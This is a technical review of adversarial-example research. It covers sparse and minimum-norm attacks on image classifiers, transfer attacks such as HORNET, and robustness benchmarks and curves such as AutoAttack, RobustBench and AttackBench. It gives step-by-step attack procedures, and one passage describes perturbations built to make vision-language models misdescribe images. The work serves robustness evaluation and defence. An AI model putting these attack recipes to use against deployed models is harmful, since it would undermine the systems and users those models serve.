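Descent on this sum removes small changes and hardly touches large ones, which is what a sparse attack needs.

The attack minimises

max(L, 0) + [1 if the model is right] + (smooth count) / d,

where L is the margin loss and d the number of entries. The count term is always below 1, so any image that fools the model scores lower than any image that doesn't, and the attacker needs no weight c. The extra 1 affects only this ranking. Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero, so it never changes a step.

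The attack starts with δ = 0, a step size α = 1 and τ = 0.3, and repeats these lines:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move δ against it by α and clip the pixels.
3. Set every entry of δ smaller than τ to zero.
4. Lower α along a cosine curve.
5. If the model errs, raise τ by 0.01α. If not, lower τ by 0.01α.
6. Save δ if the model errs and δ has fewer changed entries than the best success so far.

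In the two-input model, L = 1.2 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, suppose line 2 gives δ = (0.45, 0.15). With τ = 0.3, line 3 leaves (0.45, 0), where L is −0.15, so the attack succeeds with one nonzero entry and raises τ. If line 2 instead gave (0.36, 0.12), line 3 would leave (0.36, 0), where L is 0.12, so the attack would fail and lower τ. The second entry can stay once τ is below 0.12.

δ is sparse mainly because of the threshold. With the smooth count but no threshold, the attack changed a median of 3,004 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, most of them very slightly, compared with 32 for the full attack. According to Cinà and colleagues, moving the threshold only fine-tunes the result and makes the attack less sensitive to its settings.

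### σ-zero against other sparse attacks

The closest competitors were FMN and the slower Brendel-Bethge attack. With 1,000 steps each, the median numbers of changed entries and the seconds per image were:

| Model | FMN | Brendel-Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDN training | 29 (0.2 s) | 19 (0.8 s) | 16 (0.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 11 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 training by Croce and Hein | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 32 (0.4 s) |
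| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) | 5 (1.2 s) |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

Images that a model gets wrong without any change count as size zero, which lowers the medians of all three attacks.

With 100 steps, σ-zero still fooled every model on every image, while FMN succeeded on only 43.9% of the images for the ℓ1-trained model. But the Brendel-Bethge attack now found smaller perturbations than σ-zero on that model (a median of 37 against 43) and on several others, though it still took about ten times as long.

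σ-zero also did well at fixed bounds, although it isn't built for them. Cinà and colleagues stopped it as soon as it had a success with at most k changed entries, and compared it with Sparse-PGD, a version of PGD for ℓ0, and Sparse-RS, a random search. On XCiT-S12 with k = 100, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of the images, Sparse-PGD on 66.3% and Sparse-RS on 45.9%. Sparse-PGD won narrowly on one CIFAR-10 model, with 84.6% against 82.7% at k = 50.

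### When the default settings fail

Cinà and colleagues present σ-zero as an attack that needs no tuning, and the evidence supports this for most models. When they varied the starting threshold τ from 0 to 0.5 and σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, the median number of changed entries stayed between 12 and 14 on a robust CIFAR-10 model and between 5 and 7 on the ordinary ResNet-18. The starting threshold matters little because τ can move by about 5 in 1,000 steps if α averages about half its starting value, which is far more than the whole pixel range.

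Two CIFAR-10 models that their developers had trained against ℓ0 attacks are the exception. With the default settings, σ-zero changed a median of 144 and 187 entries, while FMN needed only 32 and 26. Raising σ to 1 and starting τ at 0.1 brought σ-zero down to 27 and 22, so the default attack alone would have made these models look several times more robust than they are. At σ = 1 the sum barely resembles a count, because a change of 0.1 adds 0.01 and a change of 1 adds 0.5. For small changes the term is close to δᵢ², an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, so the threshold has to produce the sparsity.

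### Searching over FMN's settings

Pintor and colleagues had found ℓ∞ the most difficult norm for FMN, and two papers from the same group in Cagliari tried to improve the attack by searching over its settings automatically. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) tuned FMN with two losses, two optimisers and four step-size schedules, on 100 CIFAR-10 images and nine robust models. The loss mattered far more than the optimiser or the schedule. With the margin loss, mean robust accuracy at 8/255 was between 64% and 68% whatever the optimiser and schedule, close to AutoAttack's 64%. With cross-entropy it was between 83% and 96%. On 100 images a single accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences among the margin-loss versions mean little.

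Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, rebuilt the attack before searching again. The bound now starts at infinity instead of at FMN's linear estimate of the distance, so nothing limits the perturbation until the first success. For ℓ∞ each step follows the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. The rule for the bound itself is unchanged. The attacker can then choose among:

- the margin loss, cross-entropy and DLR, the rescaled margin from AutoAttack;
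- gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and AdaMax, a variant of Adam;
- for gradient descent, a cosine schedule or one that cuts an image's step size when its loss stops improving.

That makes 12 configurations, each with settings such as the starting step size. A full grid would be slow, so the search runs 32 trials per configuration. Eight use settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges. The other 24 use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions of median distortion, and their uncertainty, to pick the untried settings most likely to improve on the best result.

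DLR was usually the best loss. Gradient descent with DLR and the cosine schedule, which is FMN's original design with a different loss, was the best configuration on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models. The paper's formula for DLR divides by the gap between the two highest scores, which would make the loss constant whenever the model is right, but the experiments used AutoAttack's code, which is correct. Cross-entropy became usable, with a median distortion on one model only 0.4% above the best.

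### What the search gains and costs

The tuned attacks reached median ℓ∞ distortions of 0.044 to 0.052 on CIFAR-10, or 11 to 13 grey levels. Mura and colleagues measure the gain over untuned FMN as robust accuracy at one bound, on 1,000 images that they had not used for tuning. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 9 models, 8/255 | ImageNet, 3 models, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
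| FMN, original settings | 68.1% | 61.7% |
| Auto-PGD, better of two losses | 65.7% | 60.2% |
| Tuned FMN, top-ranked configuration | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| Tuned FMN, best of the top three | 65.2% | – |

Tuning FMN lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points on every model, about enough to match Auto-PGD. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses the best of three configurations, chosen after seeing the test results. The configuration that tuning ranked first beat Auto-PGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four, often by a handful of images.

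One FMN run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds. Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, 35 times as long, with nearly all of that time spent on the 32 attack runs. Tuning all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes per model.

In return, one run of tuned FMN gives the accuracy at every bound, as with FAB. To get the same from Auto-PGD, Mura and colleagues ran it at five bounds per image in a binary search. This took 18 to 20 seconds per batch and reached a median distortion of 0.054, while tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and reached 0.053. These times exclude tuning. Because tuned FMN saves about 14 seconds per batch, it recovers the time spent tuning a single configuration after roughly 2,400 images. Recovering the time for all 12 takes roughly 28,000 images, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains. For a single evaluation, it makes sense to tune only the configuration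 with DLR and the cosine schedule.

### Why the smallest perturbation rarely fools another model

All of these attacks need the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can build the perturbation on a source model and hope that it also fools the target, which is called a transfer attack. Here a smaller perturbation is often worse. Suppose the two-input model is the source, and the target has the margin

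L′ = 1.3 − 2δ₁ − 2δ₂.

The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools the source lies just past (0.3, 0.3), where L′ is still 0.1, so it does not fool the target. An attack that uses its full bound of 0.35 ends at (0.35, 0.35), where L′ is −0.1, and fools both models. A minimum-norm attack stops as close as it can to the source's boundary, which may not be far enough to cross the target's.

In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) built ℓ∞ perturbations on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on defended ones. FMN fooled the source network on every image, but it fooled four defended networks on only 0.5%, 0.7%, 5.3% and 0% of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and FAB fooled the defended networks on at most a few percent.

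Transfer attacks have therefore mostly used one large bound for every image, which makes the change visible even on images that needed much less.

### A bound for each image, chosen on other models

The attacker can't see the target's boundary but can check a perturbation on models that played no part in building it. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, divide the available models into training models, which supply the gradients, and validation models, which decide when to stop:

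1. Set the bound to 4 grey levels and run a fixed-bound attack on the training models.
2. If the validation models give the true class a probability below a threshold η, stop and return the image.
3. Otherwise raise the bound by 4 and continue from the current perturbation, up to a bound of 20.

The attack only raises the bound and sends no queries to the target. With steps of 4, the chosen bound can be almost 4 grey levels higher than necessary.

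Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with three training and three validation models, and tested the results on a seventh network. They scored each success by 1 divided by its size in grey levels, so a higher reward means smaller perturbations. They added their method to three existing transfer attacks:

| Base attack | Success, one bound | Success, bound per image | Reward, one bound | Reward, bound per image |
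|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 61.1% | 69.4% | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| DTI-FGSM | 57.3% | 67.9% | 0.110 | 0.118 |
| DTMI-FGSM | 63.9% | 69.4% | 0.115 | 0.136 |

The base attacks are iterative sign attacks that alter the image randomly, smooth the gradient or add momentum to help the perturbation transfer to unseen models. The method raised their success rate and lowered distortion. For the strongest attack, the reduction in distortion corresponds to a typical perturbation size of 7.4 grey levels instead of 8.7.

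These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues report each method at the setting with the highest product of success and reward on the target, and an attacker without access to the target couldn't choose η that way. The best η also changed with the choice of models, and swapping the training and validation models changed the success rate a lot. Still, the winning entry among 1,559 teams in a 2021 ImageNet competition was based on this method. Entrants had no access to the defending models, and human referees scored the images. The winning entry's average image quality was 24% above the runner-up's.

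### Asking the target

If the target answers queries, the attacker can test each bound directly. HORNET wraps this search around any fixed-bound attack:

1. Run the attack on the source at a small bound and send the result to the target.
2. Double the bound until the target errs.
3. Search between the last failure and the first success by halving the interval. After a success try a smaller bound, and after a failure a larger one.
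4. Stop after 20 queries and return the smallest perturbation that fooled the target.

In the example with two models, starting from 0.1, the bounds 0.1 and 0.2 fail and 0.4 succeeds. Then 0.3 fails and 0.35 succeeds, so five queries give the attacker a perturbation within 8% of the target's true minimum of 0.325. For images the starting bound is 1/255. If the target misclassifies the image at bounds of 10/255 and above, five queries place the smallest successful bound between 8/255 and 16/255, and three more (at 12, 10 and 9) narrow it to a single grey level. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the gains levelled off after 5 to 7 queries. Halving the range is reliable only if a larger bound never does worse. That holds for the best possible perturbation on the target, but the attack optimises the source's loss, so a larger perturbation can sometimes fail where a smaller one worked.

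The target is used only to answer these queries, but each query needs a new run of the attack on the source. With 40 gradient steps per run, 20 queries take 800 steps.

The printed pseudocode does not implement this search. When the doubling ends, it saves the last perturbation that failed, and then accepts only successful perturbations smaller than that. It also rounds every midpoint down to a whole number, which turns an ℓ∞ bound below 1 into zero. The paper's text describes the procedure correctly, and the high success rates suggest that the code follows the text.

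Paired with PGD, HORNET was far more successful than the minimum-norm attacks:

| Attack on the undefended source | Certified defence | Calibrated training | Altered activation | Training with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, bounds up to 0.3 in steps of 0.02 | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| PGD with HORNET | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

Wu and colleagues present the middle row as the method of Liu and colleagues, but the attack in that row uses no validation model and keeps the smallest perturbation that fools the target. It also stops at a bound of 0.3, whereas HORNET may go up to 1, which lets an attacker replace the whole picture. Part of the gap in success therefore comes from HORNET's higher maximum bound rather than its better search.

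The size of HORNET's perturbations is less certain. With Auto-PGD as the inner attack, Wu and colleagues report a median of 0.003 on the model trained with extra data. Mura and colleagues needed 0.048 on what appears to be the same network, with full access to its gradients. The steps of 0.02, with the same source and inner attack, gave a median of 0.22. If 0.003 were enough for half of the images, a bound of 0.02 should nearly always have been enough for those images too. HORNET's reported medians look too small, perhaps because of a measurement error in the program.

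Using several source models helps against the hardest targets. Wu and colleagues built perturbations on every model except the target and kept the smallest one that transferred. With Auto-PGD in ℓ∞, success rose from 70.2% to 96.4% on a model that averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image, and from 53.9% to 98.4% on one that cleans the image first. Sparse changes transferred less easily. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 41.4% of the images when transferred from an undefended ImageNet network to the robust XCiT-S12, and additional source models raised this only to 48.9%.

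### Old perturbations at a smaller bound

HORNET restarts from the original image at every bound, while Carlini and Wagner's attack with shrinking bounds continues from the last solution. In *Beyond Random Starts* (November 2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested how much of a perturbation's effect remains when an attacker simply shrinks it. They trained a network called SPARK to produce perturbations that make vision-language models, which describe and answer questions about images, respond as if shown a different picture. SPARK keeps its perturbations within the bound with the tanh function, which Carlini and Wagner used to keep pixels valid. A language model compared each description of an altered image with a description of the attacker's target picture, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

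Trained for a bound of 16/255, SPARK succeeded on 53.4% of 1,000 image pairs, averaged over six models whose gradients it never used. The researchers then needed perturbations for 8/255. They tried multiplying the old ones by a constant to fit the smaller bound, and clipping them to it:

| Perturbation at 8/255 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SPARK trained for 16/255, then rescaled or clipped | at most 5.3% |
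| SPARK trained for 8/255 | 22.1% |
| PRAFAttack, a gradient attack, from a random start | 22.5% |
| PRAFAttack, starting from SPARK trained for 8/255 | 25.4% |

The smaller bound accounts for much of the drop in success, since even a perturbation made for 8/255 succeeded only 22.1% of the time. The remaining gap of about 17 points comes from reusing the old perturbation, because the best pattern of changes here depends on the bound. A linear loss would leave no gap, since the best ℓ∞ perturbation, ε · sign(g), scales with ε.

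An attack that lowers its bound therefore needs new gradient steps afterwards, and testing a clipped copy of an old successful perturbation reveals little about whether the smaller bound is enough. Shahgir and colleagues ran no gradient steps from the rescaled and clipped versions, so their test does not show that a shrunken perturbation is a bad place to resume the search. They also halved the bound in one step, while the shrinking and moving bounds on images and speech fall by at most 20% after most successes, and usually by much less.

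A good starting perturbation saves steps when it fits the bound. At 16/255, PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4% of the pairs with 50 steps from SPARK's output, and on 61.6% with 300 steps from a random start. Continuing from an earlier perturbation is easiest when the bound rises, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, because the perturbation then needs no clipping.

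## Measuring success against distortion: from one bound to the whole curve

Researchers usually sum up an attack in one number, such as its mean distortion, median distortion or success rate at one bound. A bad attack can look good by any of these measures. Suppose attacks A and B run on the same five images. The model misclassifies image 1 without any change, so its distance is 0. For the other four, the table lists the smallest successful perturbation each attack found, as an ℓ∞ size in grey levels.

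| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | fails |
| 5 | 10 | fails |

Attack B is worse than A, since it matches A on three images and fails on the other two. But B has the lower mean distortion over successes on images 2 to 5, at 3 against 5.5 for A, because the average leaves out the difficult images on which B fails. The median over all five images is 4 for both attacks, even if a failure counts as infinite distortion. At a bound of 4, both leave the model with 40% robust accuracy. They differ only at bounds of 6 and above. At 10, A reduces robust accuracy to 0%, while B leaves it at 40%.

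*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) therefore reports both the probability of success and the mean distortion of the successful attacks, and plots the probability of success against the distortion allowed.

### From distances to a curve

Robust accuracy depends on the bound, so it is a function:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / (number of images),

where dᵢ is the smallest successful perturbation found for image i. For attack A it falls in steps:

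| Bound ε | Images still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
| From 2 to just under 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| From 4 to just under 6 | 4, 5 | 40% |
| From 6 to just under 10 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 and above | none | 0% |

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the accuracy at a chosen bound with curves of this kind.

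A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances and count, but a fixed-bound attack has to be run again for each point on the curve. If PGD runs at a bound of 8, it may end with perturbations of about 8 on images 2, 3 and 4, although 2, 4 and 6 would have been enough. Each success also counts at larger bounds, which allow the same perturbation, but it does not show whether a bound of 5 would have worked. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest reducing the number of runs by using binary search to find the smallest successful bound for each image. For whole grey levels from 1 to 15, that takes four runs per image instead of 15.

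Both kinds of attack give only an upper limit on robustness. The distance an attack finds can be too large but never too small, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Certification methods, which prove that no perturbation within a bound can succeed, give lower limits, but these are often far too low.

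The gap between the measured curve and the true one can be large. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) attacked ten robust models with one limit on the total change and another on the change to each pixel. They added a reward for placing the change where the gradient on the clean image was large. With the same set of allowed perturbations, their success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 points higher than that of the best of three comparable attacks, so those attacks had made the models look more robust than they were. The new attack can also overstate robustness, because a specialised ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD was still stronger in a separate comparison.

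A curve can also expose broken attacks. A larger bound can only make an attack easier, so success should never fall as the bound grows, and it should reach 100% with no bound. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies these checks to AI-Guardian, a defence whose developers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even at an ℓ∞ bound of 2. That bound is twice the pixel range, so an attacker could have replaced the image with any other. In the developers' plots, success also sometimes fell as the bound rose. An attack designed for this defence reached a targeted success rate of more than 90% at a bound of 0.25.

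### The case for one standard bound

Before 2020, developers of defences mostly chose and tuned the attacks that tested their own models. AutoAttack removes that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD, which adapts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at one chosen class, for 100 steps against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
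3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack that follows the decision boundary, against the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search without gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The mix matters because each attack falls short on some model. When Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on every model, the largest shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD on the targeted loss.

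Attacks that leave the same robust accuracy can also succeed on different images. If an attack C finds distances of 0, 3, 3, 9 and 8 on the five images above, then at a bound of 8, A fails only on image 5 and C fails only on image 4. Each attack alone leaves 20% robust accuracy, but running both on every image lowers it to 0%.

With no tuning, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figures in the original papers on 48 of 49 models, and by over 30 points on eight of them. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a result that took 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

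RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the bound at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues evaluate every submitted model themselves. They argue for testing a model under the conditions for which its developers trained it, and they note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticised for using other conditions, very large perturbations, and averages over attacks instead of the worst case. A single bound also keeps the amount of computation manageable. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, so testing a weak model takes little computation. Scionis and colleagues later measured between 183 and 7,566 queries per image.

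The leaderboard accepts results from stronger attacks, which can show that AutoAttack overestimated a model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and more than 10 points of that drop came from Square Attack succeeding where the gradient attacks had failed. Thirty restarts of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack improves on the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points, since gradient attacks have more information and should do at least as well.

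This reliability comes partly from RobustBench's entry rules, which exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation for each input, because no standard attack tests these well. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used robustness benchmark, but it lists no ordinary models for comparison, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy each defence loses.

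### When the ranking depends on the bound

The order of two defences at one bound need not hold at another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed this on CIFAR-10 with five small networks that differ only in their training. Their robust accuracies under PGD were:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
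| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. The network in the fourth row was trained for 2/255. A buyer who does not know how large a real attacker's changes will be has no reason to prefer that bound, though a supporter of fixed bounds could argue that nobody should test a model far outside it. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two separate sets of bounds, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every bound in the first set and the other is more robust at every bound in the second.

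A single bound can also distort training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two models bent close to the bound used in their training. Risse and colleagues suspect that training had moved the decision boundary just past that bound, which improves the reported number without making the model much more robust. Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single bound.

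*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against the perturbation bound and against the number of steps or queries. The second curve helps distinguish a strong defence from an attack that stopped too early.

### AttackBench: one score for a whole curve

Curves are hard to rank by eye, particularly when they cross. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) turns each curve into a score and uses the scores to compare attacks rather than defences. The study tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original developers' code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models.

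Every attack gets at most 2,000 combined forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and stores the smallest successful perturbation found during the run. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can continue without crashing but makes no more progress.

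Cinà and colleagues divide attacks into fixed-bound and minimum-norm attacks. To compare the two classes on equal terms, they run each fixed-bound attack at ten bounds per image, chosen by a doubling and halving search like HORNET's. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps.

The score, called optimality, uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy. A smaller area means a stronger attack. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found and treats these distances as the result of an ideal attack. Let ε₀ be the bound at which the ideal curve reaches zero, and ρ₀ the model's accuracy on clean images. Then

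score = (ρ₀ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area of the ideal attack).

The product ρ₀ε₀ is the area that an attack leaves if it never succeeds within ε₀, so such an attack scores 0 and the ideal attack scores 1. (The printed formula has the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ₀. That accuracy is zero by definition, and the text explains that it means clean accuracy.)

For a step curve, the area up to ε₀ is the mean distance after capping each distance at ε₀. In the earlier example with attacks A, B and C, the smallest distances per image are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8, so ε₀ = 8. Clean accuracy is 0.8, so ρ₀ε₀ = 6.4.

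| Attack | Distances, capped at 8 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 3.8 | 2.6/2.6 = 100% |
| A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.0 | 2.4/2.6 = 92% |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 2.0/2.6 = 77% |
| C | 0, 3, 3, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 2.0/2.6 = 77% |

B fails on two images and C on none, but they tie because, under the cap, a failure counts the same as a success at 8. Cinà and colleagues therefore also list each attack's success rate without a bound. The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If image 5 needed 40 grey levels with every attack that succeeds on it, and nothing else changed, A's score would rise to 99% and C's to 96%. Scores close to 100% can therefore hide sizeable differences on the other images.

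### Rankings and faulty programs

The benchmark averages the score over the models. On CIFAR-10, the leading attacks were:

| Norm | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD for ℓ1, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the perturbation together with the weight on the loss. The same attacks won on ImageNet, except in ℓ1, where Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by 98.0% to 97.3%. Cinà, Rony and Pintor developed σ-zero, DDN and FMN, but the benchmark runs each attack with its default settings, and the benchmark's code is public.

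A fixed-bound attack with a search over bounds can thus match the best minimum-norm attacks, except in ℓ0, but it takes longer. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD took 1,086 seconds, while the minimum-norm attack PDPGD took 339. Almost all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD scored 25.6% on CIFAR-10, against 90.9% for the original code. The toolbox starts five runs at each bound where the original starts one, so the toolbox used up its queries before it tried small bounds. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The difference Cinà and colleagues found was the default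 loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and DLR in the library. Users can change both settings, so a low score may reflect a poor default rather than a poor attack.

Other problems were programming errors. The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack crashed unless all its starting images were already misclassified. The Torchattacks version of DeepFool crashed on some labels, and the Foolbox version of the ℓ0 FMN attack crashed during projection. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack ran an unnecessary second backward pass at each step, so each step used three passes of the allowance instead of two.

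The benchmark also masks a fault in some programs, which return the last perturbation of a run instead of the best one. Its wrapper keeps the best, so a user who runs such a program directly can get a worse result than its ranking suggests.

### Building an ensemble for the whole curve

None of the attacks in AttackBench reached 100%, so every one of them missed some perturbation that another found. AutoAttack combines attacks that Croce and Hein chose by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that chooses the attacks automatically, but still for a single bound. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method that chooses them automatically for the whole curve.

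They ran seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, on 17 robust models, and recorded the best distance after every ten queries. A greedy algorithm then builds the ensemble:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, compute how much a larger allowance of queries would raise the ensemble's average optimality score, divided by the number of queries added.
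3. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the total allowance is used up or nothing raises the score.

In the five-image example, the algorithm would first pick A, which scores 92%, and then C, which raises the score to 100%. It would never pick B, which scores the same as C on its own but finds nothing that A misses. DDN ranks first in ℓ2 in AttackBench but is missing from the ensembles, possibly because it also adds nothing to the other attacks.

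The ensembles come in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each contains the one before. In ℓ0, the largest gives 8,500 of its queries to σ-zero and 300 to FMN. Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 defences that had played no part in building them, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table counts the defences on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, measured over the whole curve and at the standard bound alone:

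| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | Standard bound: 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In ℓ2 the ensemble is clearly better than AutoAttack. At the standard bound, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average with 12,000 queries. In ℓ1 it needs more queries to outperform AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, the norm AutoAttack's users care about most, AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average at the standard bound and used at most 6,691 queries per image on these defences. AutoAttack still looks like the better tool for anyone who only wants to know robust accuracy at 8/255.

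The lead over the whole curve in ℓ∞ is also small, with a mean score of 99.57% against 99.23%. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten bounds per model and joined the points with straight lines. These lines lie above the true curve where it bends upwards, which makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker there. The ten runs together used far more queries than a single run does.

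### What a frontier leaves out

Scionis and colleagues call the curve of the best distances from the whole pool of attacks the attack frontier. A score of 99.9% means that an ensemble nearly matches this frontier, which may itself be far from the true minimum. The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks. On the CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under repeated random search, AutoAttack's gradient attacks alone would have left about 30%. A frontier made from those attacks would also have been near 30%, and they could all have scored very well against it. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

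They also rank defences without choosing a bound. The score is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under a defence frontier, which takes the largest distance any of the 30 defences in the study achieves on each image. This ranking barely changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but it too can shift if someone adds a defence.

Rankings at single bounds were much less stable. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten bounds in ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. Most of the ℓ∞ changes must occur at bounds below the standard one, because only one pair of defences changed order above it. At small bounds a model's rank depends largely on its clean accuracy, so many of these shifts reflect the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

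Changing the norm changes the defences' ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 defence with the best area score in ℓ∞ ranked 13th of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks ranked first in ℓ1, third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th in ℓ∞.

Because the sizes are nested, a developer can stop early. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, further queries on the new defence cannot change the order. Scionis and colleagues treat that comparison as conclusive, which is right for this ensemble, but both curves are only upper limits, and a better attack could still push the older defence's curve below the new one.

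### Small norms and visible changes

All these curves have a norm on the horizontal axis, and a norm is a poor measure of what people see. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the usual ℓ1 bound of 12 allows either a change of one grey level in 3,060 of them, which is very hard to notice, or a change from 0 to full brightness in 12 of them. The usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 grey levels in every value, or of 127 grey levels in a single value.

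An image can also look the same to people despite a large ℓ∞ distance. If a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels along a sharp edge between black and white change by the full range, so the distance is 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise developers who claim general robustness to also test rotations and shifts. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norms necessary but not sufficient, and point to work on measures closer to human perception, such as changes of colour or distances that account for moving brightness from one pixel to another.

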